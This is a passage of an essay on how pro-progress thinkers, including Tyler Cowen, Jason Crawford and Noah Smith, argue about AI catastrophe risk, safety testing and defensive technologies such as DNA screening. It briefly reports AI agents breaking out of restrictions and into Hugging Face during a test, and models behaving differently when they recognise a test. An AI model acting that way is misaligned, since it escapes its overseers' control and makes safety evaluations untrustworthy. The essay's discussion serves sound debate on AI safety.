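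Cowen avoids this result by arguing that waiting is dangerous too, which means that *q* is not close to zero. He may be right, but that is a forecast about the coming decades, and so is his view that the good from AI will considerably outweigh the bad. He makes these forecasts while telling the pessimists that nobody can make theirs. A defender could reply that optimism about technology has centuries of evidence behind it, whereas the pessimists are describing machines that nobody has built. The strength of this reply depends on how much we can infer from that history.

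### Fire and the printing press

Cowen's two main examples are the printing press and fire. Nobody in Gutenberg's time foresaw that the press would help bring about the scientific and industrial revolutions, or that it would spread the writings of Lenin, Hitler and Mao. Cowen suggests that it may also have contributed to the Wars of Religion. He still thinks anyone replaying history would choose the press "in a heartbeat." For fire, he imagines an early objector who warns that everything will burn and that fire could kill everyone.

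The examples are good evidence that even an accurate list of harms is not enough to justify stopping a technology. A critic in 1450 who predicted a century of religious war would have been right, but banning the printing press would still have been a mistake. Progress writers have reason to insist on this, since people have often blocked useful technologies by listing what could go wrong.

Past technologies are much weaker evidence that humanity will survive AI. Nobody can look back on a technology that killed everyone, so every historical example is one that people survived. Surviving three rounds of Russian roulette likewise doesn't show that the game is safe. The record is evidence that inventions in general are unlikely to be fatal, but we can learn little from it about an invention that differs from the others in a way that matters.

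People have also foreseen particular dangers quite well when they understood how the harm would happen. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard conceived of a nuclear chain reaction and saw that it could produce a bomb, years before anyone built one. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland correctly predicted that the gases in refrigerators and spray cans would damage the ozone layer. They could foresee these dangers without being able to predict the next fifty years of history. Whether people who worry about AI are in a similar position depends on how well they understand the mechanism of harm, which is much less clear for AI than for uranium.

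Mowshowitz similarly argues that someone could have predicted, in broad terms, that humans with fire would multiply and dominate other animals, at the animals' expense. He compares this with the version of the Prometheus myth he learned, in which the gods keep fire from humans because humans with fire would come to displace them. His prediction about AI is equally general. He expects that if people create something smarter and faster than themselves that can copy itself and pursue goals, it will end up in control. Predictions easily seem obvious once they have come true, so I would not give the fire example much weight. But he is right that a prediction can matter even if it is vague about the details.

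### Whether uncertainty is a reason to feel safe

Scott Alexander's reply, *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, criticizes the step from "nobody can predict this" to "every specific scenario is improbable." The fallacy is concluding that a situation will be fine because it is completely uncertain. Alexander said he could not work out the best form of Cowen's argument, so he considered three possible versions.

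One version of the argument relies on base rates. Humanity has survived perhaps a hundred major inventions since agriculture, so the chance that the next one is fatal must be tiny. Alexander replies that no hundred-mile-long alien starship has ever destroyed humanity either, but that would not reassure anyone if astronomers spotted one approaching Earth. He adds that someone could just as easily choose a different base rate. By his count, more intelligent species have replaced their ancestors about a dozen times in human evolution, and wiped them out every time. This history is doubtful, since *Homo habilis* and *Homo erectus* seem to have shared East Africa for hundreds of thousands of years. But Alexander's argument doesn't depend on it, because his point was that the answer depends on the comparison class and that Cowen had given no reason for choosing his.

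Another version of the argument holds that there are so many possible futures that each one is unlikely, and extinction is only one of them. This seems closest to what Cowen wrote. But extinction is a group of scenarios, and their probabilities add up. If a hundred scenarios for AI were equally likely and thirty of them ended in disaster, each would have a 1 percent chance, but the total chance of disaster would be 30 percent. Alexander notes that people can also make any outcome look rare by splitting the other outcomes more finely.

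The remaining version treats anything unproven as impossible. Alexander recalls doctors in early 2020 who said there was no evidence that the new coronavirus spread between people, before anyone had studied the question.

Alexander put the chance of human extinction from AI at 33 percent. Cowen had called the danger a "distant possibility," and Alexander asked whether that meant 1 percent, 10 percent or 33 percent. The complaint is fair, because calling something distant is a judgment about its probability, which a consistent agnostic would not make.

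But Alexander's reply has the same problem he found in Cowen's reasoning, because its result depends on how the scenarios are divided up. He says that someone who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50 percent, so a person who knows nothing about AI should give extinction even odds. If the same person lists three outcomes (extinction, survival in worse conditions, survival in better ones) and treats them as equally likely, extinction has one chance in three. Mowshowitz has a version of this problem too when he argues that most possible arrangements of matter, or most possible minds, would be worthless to humans. That may be true, but AI companies don't pick minds at random.

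Some psychology supports Cowen's remark about pessimism, but the remark does not help him much here. When Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a politically active woman called Linda, most people judged her more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Added detail makes a story more convincing but less probable, so a vivid account of how AI kills everyone probably persuades people more than it should. Mowshowitz objected that he had almost never heard a worried person reason the way Cowen described. Even if many do, this would explain why people overrate the danger but not show how large it is, and the doctors in Alexander's example made the opposite mistake.

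### The people who predicted AI's progress

Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a young economist, agreed with much of Cowen's essay. Cowen had told him that he was one of the best young economists he had met and should probably skip graduate school, as Aschenbrenner recalls in a passage that Cowen reposted in *Leopold Aschenbrenner on AGI, and security matters* (2024). In *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk*, Aschenbrenner (2023) accepted that AI would be transformative and that the good would likely outweigh the bad. He also thought the United States had to stay ahead of China, but he disagreed with Cowen's view that nobody could foresee the danger.

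Aschenbrenner based his argument partly on Cowen's record. A year earlier, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, had argued that AGI could arrive soon, and Cowen had responded that such forecasts made his head hurt. AI then advanced much faster than most people expected. Aschenbrenner argued that the people who had foreseen this were largely those building the systems, and that they were worried. He named Dario Amodei, Jared Kaplan and others who had built GPT-3 and then left OpenAI to found Anthropic because they thought OpenAI was doing too little about safety.

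Their record deserves some weight, but having forecast AI's progress correctly does not show that they are right about its dangers. Researchers made those forecasts by plotting how performance improved as models grew and extending the curve, and nobody had a similar curve for how likely an AI was to turn on its makers.

Aschenbrenner's main claim doesn't need one, though. He said that researchers did not know how to make a very capable AI reliably follow orders. That was a claim about engineering in 2023, and Cowen had allowed that people can see a short way ahead. Aschenbrenner compared AGI to nuclear weapons. During the Cold War, he wrote, stray geese nearly triggered warning systems that could have led to a launch, and nobody needs a "nine-part argument" (Cowen's phrase for the reasoning he disliked) to want reliable control over such a weapon. He estimated about a 5 percent chance of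 an existential catastrophe from AI over twenty years. OpenAI's loss of control over its agents in July 2026 fits his claim about engineering but is not evidence for the 5 percent estimate.

### Whether anyone can wait

Cowen's critics mostly accepted that the world could not stay as it was. Mowshowitz did not think he could prevent GPT-5, and he shared Cowen's enthusiasm for nearly every earlier technology. But he answered the airplane question differently. If everyone on Earth must eventually board some plane, he would work on airplane safety before putting them on this one.

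Aschenbrenner thought Cowen had given people too few choices. He compared the debate to the one over Covid, when some people wanted permanent lockdowns and others wanted to let the virus spread, and developing vaccines quickly turned out to be better than either. He recalled that in March 2020 the German health minister went from saying Covid was nothing to worry about to saying it was inevitable within about two days, and recommended doing nothing both times. For AI, Aschenbrenner proposed billion-dollar research efforts on alignment and independent auditors to test powerful models. Companies would commit to withholding any model that had catastrophic abilities and failed the safety checks. Cowen already favored alignment work, so on this point they differed mostly over how much of it to do and how urgently.

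Aschenbrenner sided with Cowen on China, arguing that disarmament is unstable when technology is moving fast because a country that cheats can quickly overtake those that stopped. Mowshowitz was less convinced that China could make real progress without copying American work. Using hypothetical odds he did not endorse, he said that if humanity had a 50 percent chance of dying when Americans built AGI first and a 75 percent chance when China did, building it first might be the right choice, but people should do so knowing the odds and "with heavy hearts." He objected to treating a danger as close to zero just because nobody had measured it.

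Recent events give some support to Cowen's pessimism about an agreement. Rest of World reported that China rejected Amodei's September 2026 call to slow AI development. Liron Shapira, a podcast host who fears AI, links to the report in *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright*.

### The demand for a model

According to a footnote by Aschenbrenner, Cowen complained that Alexander and Mowshowitz had not applied historical analysis or dealt with China. The complaint fits Alexander, who wrote almost entirely about probability, but is less fair to Mowshowitz, who discussed the printing press and China at some length.

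In May 2023 Cowen discussed AI risk on EconTalk, the economist Russ Roberts's podcast. According to the episode description, which Cowen posted in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023), he argued that people worried about AI risk need a more convincing case and are too ready to give the state more power. A forum post, *Tyler Cowen's challenge to develop an 'actual mathematical model' for AI X-Risk*, quotes him as saying that he had looked for a mathematical model of how the world is supposed to end and had found none in about twenty years of discussion. People worried about Covid or climate change, by contrast, had published many models that others could dispute and test against data. He said he was not dismissing the idea, only inviting its supporters to "join the discourse of science."

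One reader replied that ten million years ago, nobody could have modeled the threat that the descendants of chimpanzees (as the reader put it) would pose to the descendants of ground sloths. The two groups lived on different continents, a sloth could crush a chimpanzee, and no trend in the data pointed to weapons. Anyone predicting the threat would have had to tell a speculative story, and the story would have been right. The example shows that a danger can be real even if nobody can model it, but it doesn't help anyone tell the true speculative stories from the many false ones, which is what Cowen wanted the models for.

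Another reader suggested that a useful model would predict which of two kinds of self-improvement AI research resembles. In the computer game Factorio, mining machines produce the materials for more mining machines, and their number grows exponentially until the ore runs out. A compiler, a program that turns code into something a computer can run, can also be used on itself to make a faster compiler, but the gains soon stop. The two differ in how much each round of improvement adds to the next. The reader offered $300 for such a model and suggested checking that it did not also predict that a self-improving AI had taken over in 1982.

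A third reader built a simple simulation in which AI systems become better aligned at first, then rapidly less aligned once their skill at deception exceeds people's ability to oversee them. The reader sent it to Cowen, who reportedly agreed that it was interesting but not actual evidence. I think he was right, because the reader had to assume how fast deception and oversight would improve, and those assumptions produced the result.

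Economists have since put extinction into formal models. In *The economics of AI apocalypse*, James Pethokoukis, who writes the pro-growth newsletter *Faster, Please!*, describes one paper by Jakub Growiec and a co-author. He read it as a sign that some people worried about AI want to end its development altogether. Such a model can show how much safety is worth at a given probability of catastrophe, but someone has to supply that probability, and Cowen's main argument is that nobody knows it.

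This makes his request strange, because if the long-run effects of radical technology are unforeseeable, no model of them could pass his test. Epidemiologists can check their models because epidemics keep happening, but human extinction can happen only once. People worried about AI risk could still model and test parts of the process, such as how often AI agents escape their restrictions or how often monitors catch an AI that is lying. These are short-run questions, and the answers would be evidence even by Cowen's standards.

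### Cowen's view since 2023

Cowen was skeptical of the danger before he wrote the essay. New Savanna's *Tyler Cowen on the existential risk of AI* (2023) quotes a December 2022 talk at the University of St Andrews in which he treated the effective altruists' fear of AI mostly as a question for historians and sociologists, who might explain how it had become mixed up with fighting malaria. According to Book Haven's *Tyler Cowen*, he told Jon Baskin in the interview in The Point that he had "never been convinced that AI will rise up and destroy the world."

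His view of how far AI will reach has changed more. Forecasts of AGI once made his head hurt, but in March 2026 he published a monograph with "the Pending AI Revolution" in its title. Its last chapter considers what will replace marginalism, the style of economic reasoning his blog is named after. In New Savanna's *Tyler Cowen has thrown in the towel* (2026), a blogger who read the chapter joked that Cowen was waiting for the machines to take over. New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits think it will* (2026) describes a keynote in which Cowen, much as in 2023, was optimistic about the long run and expected AI to leave many people disoriented. He also thought human bottlenecks would limit AI's effect on growth to about half a percentage point a year.

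In July 2026 Cowen signed *We Must Act Now*, a statement that the economist Erik Brynjolfsson organized with three colleagues. Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) lists him among the signatories, along with Paul Krugman and Niall Ferguson. AP reported that the statement warns AI may become radically more powerful within ten years and could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. It also calls for "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" to steer AI (Stone Center, *We Must Act Now*, 2026).

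The statement is about jobs and living standards, so Cowen's signature is not evidence that he has come to fear extinction. Nor does it contradict his modest growth estimate, because the signatories wrote only that AI "could" have these effects. But his signature fits awkwardly with radical agnosticism. On a Cato Institute podcast, the economist John Cochrane mocked the signatories for wanting to steer AI while admitting that they didn't understand what it would do. He would rather wait and deal with problems as they appear. Cowen evidently thinks that people can prepare for an economic upheaval they cannot predict in detail, which is close to what Aschenbrenner had told him about the danger from AI.

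Cowen has repeatedly asked people who worry about AI risk to state their fears in a form that others can check. Yglesias (2026) reported in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.* that by September 2026 Cowen was challenging them to make predictions that investors could trade on.

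## Jason Crawford's case for safety as part of progress

Jason Crawford accepts that AI is dangerous, as he thinks most new technologies are, and asks what engineers should do about it. Unlike Cowen, he does not ask for a model of the danger. He regards safety as something people have to produce, like steel or vaccines, and wants the progress movement to be as proud of safety as it is of railroads.

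In *A plea for solutionism on AI safety*, a 2023 essay on his blog, The Roots of Progress, Jason Crawford made the case to fellow optimists that safety is part of progress. People who love technology, he wrote, are tempted to answer talk of AI doom by playing down the risk. He asked them to consider the risk as if nobody were fighting over it. Even an AI with no bad aims, he argued, could cause disasters through ordinary software bugs if it ran power plants, cargo ships and financial markets. He also warned that the public was already worried and would adopt some other program if nobody offered a way to make AI safe while continuing to build it. He feared a new agency that would demand proof of safety and, as he thinks happened with nuclear power, approve nothing for decades.

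### Between complacency and defeatism

Crawford calls his attitude solutionism and develops it in *The Techno-Humanist Manifesto*, a book he serialized in 2024 and 2025, which defends technology as a means to human well-being. One section, *Blind optimism is not a cure for blind pessimism*, tells the story of the chemist William Crookes, who warned in 1898 that Europe would run short of wheat. Crookes calculated that at existing yields population would outgrow the supply after 1931. Fertilizer could raise yields, but the only large source was Chile's nitrate fields, which farmers would exhaust within years if they used as much as they needed. Crookes called on chemists to make fertilizer from the nitrogen in the air. Fritz Haber and Carl Bosch had done it by 1913, and their process now supplies over 99 percent of the world's nitrogen fertilizer.

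Crookes got the date wrong. The 1931 wheat crop set a record, partly because tractors and hardier varieties had made more land worth farming. But he was right about both the problem and the solution, and Crawford admires him for being alarmed about the problem while confident it could be solved.

Crawford contrasts Crookes with the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who opened *The Population Bomb* (1968) by declaring that the battle to feed humanity was over. Because Ehrlich saw no way to grow the food, he called for compulsory population control if voluntary methods failed. Meanwhile, Norman Borlaug was crossbreeding wheat by hand, and Mexican yields more than tripled. Crawford concludes that optimists who deny problems and pessimists who deny solutions both do nothing useful. He puts much of the AI debate in those two groups.

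### How engineers dealt with fire, drugs and smog

Crawford supports his case with histories that he thinks progress writers have neglected. *Progress happens because solutions create new problems to solve* begins with electricity. People expected it to prevent fires because it replaced open flames, but insurers suffered heavy losses in buildings they had thought safe, and some suspected arson. By the early 1890s they had traced the fires to exposed wiring and badly made heaters, and they sponsored a testing organization, Underwriters' Laboratories (UL).

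Engineers at Underwriters Laboratories (UL) bent and stretched wire, soaked it to see whether current leaked, and loaded building columns with a hydraulic ram inside a furnace. They set a toaster meant to sell for ten cents on a pine board, and flames enveloped it within six minutes. They also bought goods on the open market, so a manufacturer could not pass the tests by submitting unusually good samples. By 1923 UL was labeling over half a billion items a year. Buyers would pay significantly more for a labeled product, which gave manufacturers a reason to pay for the tests.

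Drug testing took longer to work out. A 1938 law required American companies to test drugs for safety before selling them, but nobody had settled how. Scientists at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) spent two decades on the question. Their 1959 guidelines specified how many animals to use at each dose (at least 15 to 20 rats of each sex and six dogs) and how long to watch them. If the lethal dose differed widely between species and researchers had no other basis for comparing the animals with people, they were to assume humans were as sensitive as the most sensitive species.

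Crawford's last example is smog. Carmakers adjusted engines and built steam cars before they settled on the catalytic converter, which breaks down pollutants in the exhaust. By the early 1980s, emissions of carbon monoxide and unburned fuel were 96 percent below 1960s levels.

From these cases Crawford concludes that there is no tradeoff between safety and progress, because safety is part of progress. In the same chapter he grants that there is a tradeoff between safety and speed, since testing delays new drugs. These claims are consistent, but they don't settle whether AI development should slow down. If progress includes safety, a slower AI industry might make more progress than a fast one, provided the delay improved safety enough. Someone who wants to pause AI development could accept Crawford's definition and disagree with him only about what a pause would achieve.

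Government also plays a larger part in these histories than in Crawford's preferred remedies for AI. Insurers created UL, but drug companies had to be made to test by a law, passed the year after a toxic medicine killed more than 100 people. Carmakers developed the converter because clean-air legislation required drastic cuts in emissions. Crawford acknowledges this, but argues that activists and governments can help once a problem is visible, while preventing one depends on the researchers at the frontier, who see it first.

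Crawford's model for prevention is the 1975 Asilomar conference. Biologists who had learned to splice genes between organisms saw that they might create dangerous germs and voluntarily stopped certain experiments for about eight months while they worked out precautions for each level of risk. He thinks AI companies are following this pattern. Before OpenAI released its o1 model in 2024, for example, testers checked whether it would help with cyberattacks or weapons, whether it could copy itself to another computer, and whether it would scheme against its user.

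Crawford thinks people disagree about AI partly because they use different standards of safety. His *What does it mean for AI to be "safe"?* (2023) proposes four levels, from technologies too dangerous for anyone to use safely, such as the deadliest pathogens, to those so safe that nobody can do serious harm with them. In between are airliners, which only trained professionals should fly, and cars, which are safe unless the driver is reckless or malicious. If AI belongs in the middle, the person who calls it safe and the person who calls it dangerous are both right, as The Roots of Progress' *Levels of safety for AI and other technologies* points out. The scale works well for misuse but less well for an AI agent that acts on its own, because it ranks technologies mostly by how careful the user has to be.

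### The exchange with Clara Collier

Crawford was most specific about AI policy in his 2024 letters to Clara Collier, where he supported thorough testing of models before release and monitoring afterward. He wanted something like responsible scaling policies, in which a company commits in advance to stronger safeguards when its models reach stated abilities. He also wanted to strengthen defenses against pandemics and cyberattacks, whether or not AI causes them.

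Crawford opposed any new agency that would have to approve AI systems before release, especially one that believed they had to be "proven safe." He also opposed licenses for AI chips, computing clusters or training runs (the computation that produces a model), and the global tracking he thought such licenses would require. He would still have AI companies do much of what a cautious regulator might ask, but without needing anyone's permission to train or release their systems.

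A company might still find a danger and release the model anyway. Crawford compares METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, to UL. But UL was backed by insurers, who wanted the tests because they paid for fire damage, and AI testers have no backer with the same stake. In the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Jason Crawford on Progress and Risks from AI* (2023), he discussed insurance, subsidies and bug bounties (rewards for reporting flaws) as ways to handle AI risk. Insurance could plausibly cover something like the attack on Hugging Face, but not a catastrophe that bankrupted the insurers or left nobody to file a claim, so premiums would give companies little reason to prevent one.

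Collier thought competent regulators could be good for an industry, and gave aviation as an example. But she did not defend an approval agency for AI in particular, and said she had no ideological commitment for or against any measure. She conceded one of Crawford's favorite points, that overregulating nuclear power was a terrible mistake. She thought the mistake grew out of reasonable fears about nuclear weapons and fallout, and that people who raise an alarm about a real risk can't easily control how strongly the public responds. She could imagine her own side making the same mistake with AI.

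Crawford had warned that effective altruists might become "neo-Luddites" in practice, even if they loved technology. Collier answered that much of their safety work is building things. She mentioned Kevin Esvelt, an MIT biologist whose projects include security for DNA synthesis machines, monitoring of wastewater for viruses, and germicidal light. Her AI-safety colleagues in Berkeley were designing better tests and finding ways to get useful work out of AI systems that might be dangerous.

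She was also skeptical of the movement's nostalgia for the confident 1950s. Most of the era's key technologies, such as cars, radio and electrification, were developed between roughly the 1880s and the 1930s, when people were often frightened by how quickly life was changing. She suspected that mid-century confidence came more from stability than from rapid progress. If she is right, public anxiety about AI may be a normal response to fast change rather than the sign of cultural decline that progress writers often see in it.

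### Building the protection first

The two agreed most about differential technology development, or building protective technologies first, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in 2002. Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues (2022) later sorted protective technologies by how they work. Some make the dangerous technology safer, as the catalytic converter did for cars. Others limit the harm it can do, as vaccines do, or replace it, as solar power can replace coal.

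The benefit comes from shortening the time people are exposed to a danger without protection. Suppose a new technology carries a 2 percent chance of disaster each year until a defense exists. If the defense takes ten years, the total chance of disaster is about 18 percent. If it takes three, the chance is about 6 percent. Delaying the dangerous technology by seven years would reduce the risk by the same amount. Crawford prefers to speed up the defense. That has a practical advantage, since anyone with money can fund a vaccine, while a delay works only if nearly everyone who could build the technology joins in.

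Crawford complains that people recommend the idea in general far more often than they work out what to do in a particular field, and that without such detail it becomes a call to slow everything down. He also doubts that anyone can reliably predict which technologies will protect people and which will harm them. Collier had noted that Bostrom's original essay suggested people might need AGI sooner, to protect them from self-replicating nanomachines. Crawford took this as an example of how hard the future is to predict.

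Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, offered a version with more appeal to technologists. *My Techno-Optimism* (2023), written partly in response to Andreessen, proposes "d/acc," where the *d* can stand for defensive, decentralized or differential and "acc" stands for acceleration. Buterin asks whether a technology makes it easier to attack or to defend. Where defense is easy, as in the Swiss mountains, people have often governed themselves without a powerful ruler. He therefore wants to speed up progress on vaccines, clean indoor air, secure software and tools for checking information, preferably in forms that no central authority has to run.

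Buterin shares Crawford's fear of concentrated power but makes more of an exception for AI, which he considers different in kind from earlier inventions. In January 2025 he suggested starting with legal liability for those who build and use AI. If that proved too weak, he would require large AI machines to get weekly authorization from international bodies. By withholding it, those bodies could cut the world's AI computing power by 90 percent or more for a year or two at a critical moment. This would be hard to reconcile with Crawford's rejection of chip licensing, although both men start from the idea of building defenses.

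In 2025 the Institute for Progress published *The Launch Sequence*, a collection of project proposals on AI, science and security that supplies the kind of detail Crawford asked for. "The Great Refactor," by Herbie Bradley and Girish Sastry, proposes using AI to translate 100 million lines of old C and C++ code into the programming language Rust by 2030, at a cost of about $100 million. Much of the world's essential code is written in C and C++, which let a faulty program read or overwrite memory it should not touch. Hackers constantly exploit such errors, and Rust prevents most of them. Other proposals deal with protecting AI models from theft by foreign governments, detecting hidden behavior planted in a model, and spotting new pathogens by sequencing genetic material.

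In a February digest, Crawford (2026) agreed with a similar remark by Buterin. Someone had shown off a web browser that AI agents wrote in 3 million lines of code, and Buterin said he would be more impressed by 3,000 lines with a mathematical proof that the browser's security had no bugs. But AI that can repair old code can also find the holes in it, and an attacker needs to find only one before anyone repairs it.

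### Screening DNA orders

Screening of DNA orders shows how a protective technology can develop. Biologists can order DNA by sending a sequence to a company, which makes the molecule and ships it. In 2002 researchers built a working poliovirus from DNA pieces they had ordered by mail. Companies that screen orders check each sequence against those of dangerous pathogens and toxins, and their staff look into the customer when something matches. Many of the larger companies have done this voluntarily since 2009.

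A buyer can try to evade screening by splitting a dangerous sequence among several companies, hiding it inside harmless DNA, or changing it slightly. SecureDNA, a project of Esvelt's that Crawford praised in his letters to Collier, checks stretches as short as 30 DNA letters and looks for altered versions of dangerous sequences as well as exact matches. The system compares encrypted data, so it reveals neither the customer's order nor the list of dangerous sequences.

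Esvelt and two colleagues, Rey Edison and Shay Toner, also tested the industry by ordering disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 companies, 36 of which shipped them. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers used AI to redesign toxins so that their sequences looked unfamiliar, and screening software missed many of them. After its makers patched it, the software caught about 97 percent of the versions most likely to work.

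This is very close to what UL did with toasters. Experts attacked the product, found how it failed, and fixed it before anyone died. But a company that screens carefully pays for the staff and may lose customers to one that doesn't, while everyone benefits. In 2024 the White House told federal agencies to require the scientists they fund to buy only from companies that screen, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered a revision of that policy. A law covering every seller would be narrow and would not require anyone to approve a new technology, so Crawford's objections to AI agencies don't seem to apply to it.

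Germicidal light is easier to get adopted than DNA screening, which has no everyday benefit. Far-UVC, a form of ultraviolet light, kills microbes in the air but barely penetrates human skin, and people may pay for a lamp that prevents colds without thinking about bioterrorism. Collier recalled telling friends who wanted far-UVC as a defense against engineered pandemics that progress people would probably like it too, because colds and flu reduce workers' productivity. About two days later, Crawford tweeted the same point.

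### Testing in 2026

In 2024, Crawford put testing before release first among the measures he supported. In February 2026, his digest reported that Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models for deception, had examined Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo found no egregious misalignment, but it declined to give a formal assessment because the model so often remarked that it was being tested. Such testing is much less informative if a model behaves differently when it recognizes a test.

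He also reprinted a warning from Chris Painter of METR that "we are not prepared." Models were getting nearly perfect scores on the question-and-answer tests meant to detect dangerous abilities, and Painter feared that "the water might boil before we can get the thermometer in." Painter added that a company that stopped on its own would probably just lose ground to a less cautious rival. UL's tests did not become outdated so quickly, since a toaster test remained useful for years.

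Anthropic researchers had suggested that a powerful AI might fail more often as a "hot mess," making erratic mistakes like those behind industrial accidents, than by relentlessly pursuing a wrong goal. In his comments on misalignment, Crawford agreed that people had underrated the accidents, which is close to what he wrote in 2023 about bugs in power plants. But he doubted that pursuit of a wrong goal would remain the less likely failure, because AI systems were rapidly becoming more coherent and so more able to pursue such a goal effectively. He found that danger no less worrying than before. His view of regulation seems to have changed less. Under the heading "AI regulation that kills creativity," the same digest quotes Dean Ball's criticism of a New York bill that would make real estate brokers file yearly assessments of their use of AI.

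### A danger that allows one attempt

Crawford's histories all involve repeated failures, such as the many fires that insurers could study and the decades of smog in Los Angeles. One reader who replied to his 2023 essay *A plea for solutionism on AI safety* on LessWrong, the rationalists' main forum, divided solutionism into two kinds. An optimistic solutionist thinks that nearly any serious attempt at safety will work and that mistakes will be mild. A pessimistic one thinks that safe AI is possible but very hard, that the first ten ideas will fail for complicated reasons, and that one mistake could doom everyone. The reader held the pessimistic view and thought it might justify halting AI until people knew how to build it safely.

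A reader in the same discussion pointed out that, in Crookes's case, the difficulty of making fertilizer from air depended on chemistry, which turned out to be manageable. If the chemistry had been harder, people would have had to ration nitrogen while they searched for a solution. "Reality is not required to send you problems within your capability to solve," the reader wrote. Crawford's examples show that people often find solutions in time, but he chose those examples because people did.

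Crawford has addressed the extreme case only briefly. Babcock, in *All of James Babcock's Comments + Replies*, asked him about a "hard takeoff," in which AI improves itself too quickly for people to respond. Crawford said he could not prove it wouldn't happen, but that such scenarios were extremely difficult to reason about and "well outside our ability to predict." That is an honest answer, but solutionism starts by identifying the problem, so it has little to offer here. His answer is also close to Cowen's position and shares its weakness.

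Crawford's approach is more useful against dangers that people can at least partly describe. Engineers can cause small failures on purpose, as Esvelt's group did with the influenza fragments. That test worked because a company that receives a test order cannot distinguish it from a real one. AI tests are less reliable because models can sometimes tell a test from real use, as Apollo found. The tests can also cause harm outside the test environment, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while taking one.

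Hardening the world does not depend on how an AI behaves during a test. An AI that wanted to release a virus would face the same DNA screening and germicidal lamps as a terrorist. Crawford favors several layers of defense for this reason. If three layers each stop 90 percent of attempts and fail independently, only one attempt in a thousand gets through. But a capable adversary might get past all three by finding a weakness they share, such as a common piece of software.

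The remaining option is a temporary halt. Crawford accepts narrow or temporary bans on research. He would ban certain experiments that make pathogens more dangerous, because the risk is large and the benefit minor, and he praises the pause before Asilomar. Halting one kind of AI research, such as work on self-improving systems, until developers had reliable controls might seem to meet the same standard. In 2024, though, he treated calls to pause AI as the result of favoring safer technology without working out the details. The geneticists could stop for eight months because they were waiting for laboratory precautions they already had a good idea how to write. Supporters of an AI pause would have to specify what result would end it. If tests kept getting less informative while models kept improving, Crawford would have to say what he would do instead.

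## Pro-growth writers who came to fear catastrophe

Noah Smith, Michael Nielsen and Matthew Yglesias all want more growth and more technology, and all three have concluded that AI could cause a catastrophe. Smith promotes industry, trade and invention on his blog. Nielsen wrote a widely read article with Patrick Collison on why science yields less for the money than it used to. Yglesias, who writes the newsletter Slow Boring, has campaigned for years for more housing, and in his book *One Billion Americans* (2020) he argues for tripling the US population. Their worry is therefore hard to attribute to a dislike of progress. They came to it by different routes, and Smith first spent almost three years arguing the other way.

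### Smith's case against doom

Smith published *LLMs are not going to destroy the human race* in 2023, a few months after ChatGPT came out. LLMs, or large language models, are the programs behind chatbots. He listed six ways humanity could die out quickly, including nuclear war, bioweapons and extermination by robots, and asked how a program that only produced text could cause each one. He thought it would be absurd to let a chatbot's answers launch missiles, and said robots did not take orders in ordinary language. A terrorist could ask a chatbot for help with a weapon, but Smith argued that it was only a faster search engine because it had learned what it knew from published material. A chatbot might also persuade people to destroy themselves, but he replied that cults and despots already do that, and that a civilization so easily persuaded would not have lasted anyway.

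Smith also addressed a scenario, partly Eliezer Yudkowsky's, in which AI systems steal money from banks, trick a lab into making a germ and pay someone to release it. He wrote that no existing program could do most of this unless engineers built and trained it to. Some readers replied that people worried about AI did not expect the chatbots of 2023 to kill anyone, but were concerned about how fast AI was improving and how hard it was to control. Their objection was a good one, because engineers went on to build much of what Smith said was missing.

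Smith was still fairly calm in December 2025, when he published *My thoughts on AI safety*. He allowed that a superintelligence might kill everyone, but said that a species too afraid of extinction to invent anything would be wasting its time in the universe. People who had felt that way about agriculture, he argued, would have remained hunter-gatherers. He also thought a superintelligence would probably coexist with humanity, because by the time an AI could run the physical world, it would understand that cooperation works better than genocide in the long run. He noted that smarter people and richer societies tend to be more peaceful.

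One of Smith's comparisons counts against this argument. He likens a robot takeover to what European settlers did to Native American civilization, but the Europeans were richer and had better technology. Rich countries keep the peace with each other partly because they profit from trade and would suffer in a war. An AI that ran its own mines, chip factories and robots would gain little from trading with people and might have little to fear from fighting them, so the argument works best for an AI that still needs humans.

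### What changed in February 2026

Two months later, in *Updated thoughts on AI risk*, Smith wrote that he had become much more worried. He said he had been wrong in 2023 to assume that a language model could only talk, because computer code is a language too. In one way code is easier to learn than English, because running a program shows whether it works. By 2026 people were "vibe-coding," describing a program in ordinary words and letting AI agents write, test and run it. A model that can do this can act on anything that computers control, so he needed to reconsider the disasters he had listed as impossible.

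Robots still ranked low among his worries, because an AI would need people to do physical work for years. He was somewhat more worried about starvation. Tractors, harvesters and food plants run on software, which AI will soon write, and a malicious update could stop them. If few people can program by then, nobody may be able to repair the damage. He cited a trial by Anthropic in which software developers learned to use an unfamiliar code library, some with AI help. On a quiz about the library minutes later, those who had used AI scored 17 percent lower. Smith did not rank this danger highest because several companies build AI, and people could probably use one company's system to fix what another's had broken.

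Smith's greatest fear was bioterrorism. He imagined a near future in which robots do most of the work in virology labs, and a terrorist who has stripped the safeguards from an AI model tells it to design a hundred deadly viruses, break into the labs' computers and have the labs make them. In his 2023 scenario, the terrorist got an answer from a chatbot but still had to do all the work that the AI does in the new version. Smith thought competition would remove the obvious safeguard, a person who checks what the lab is making, because a lab without one would be faster and cheaper.

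He offered some evidence that AI already had enough knowledge to help. His essay, as republished in Asia Times, describes a test of practical lab problem-solving that researchers built with virologists. Virologists with doctorates averaged 22.1 percent on questions in their own specialties, while OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8 percent. This weakens the search-engine argument, since such know-how is hard to look up. But the test only measured answers to questions, so a high score does not show that a beginner with the same model could make a virus. According to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, the warnings rest on limited evidence, and informed people still disagree about them, because nobody has yet carried out such an attack.

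### Chatbot, genie, god

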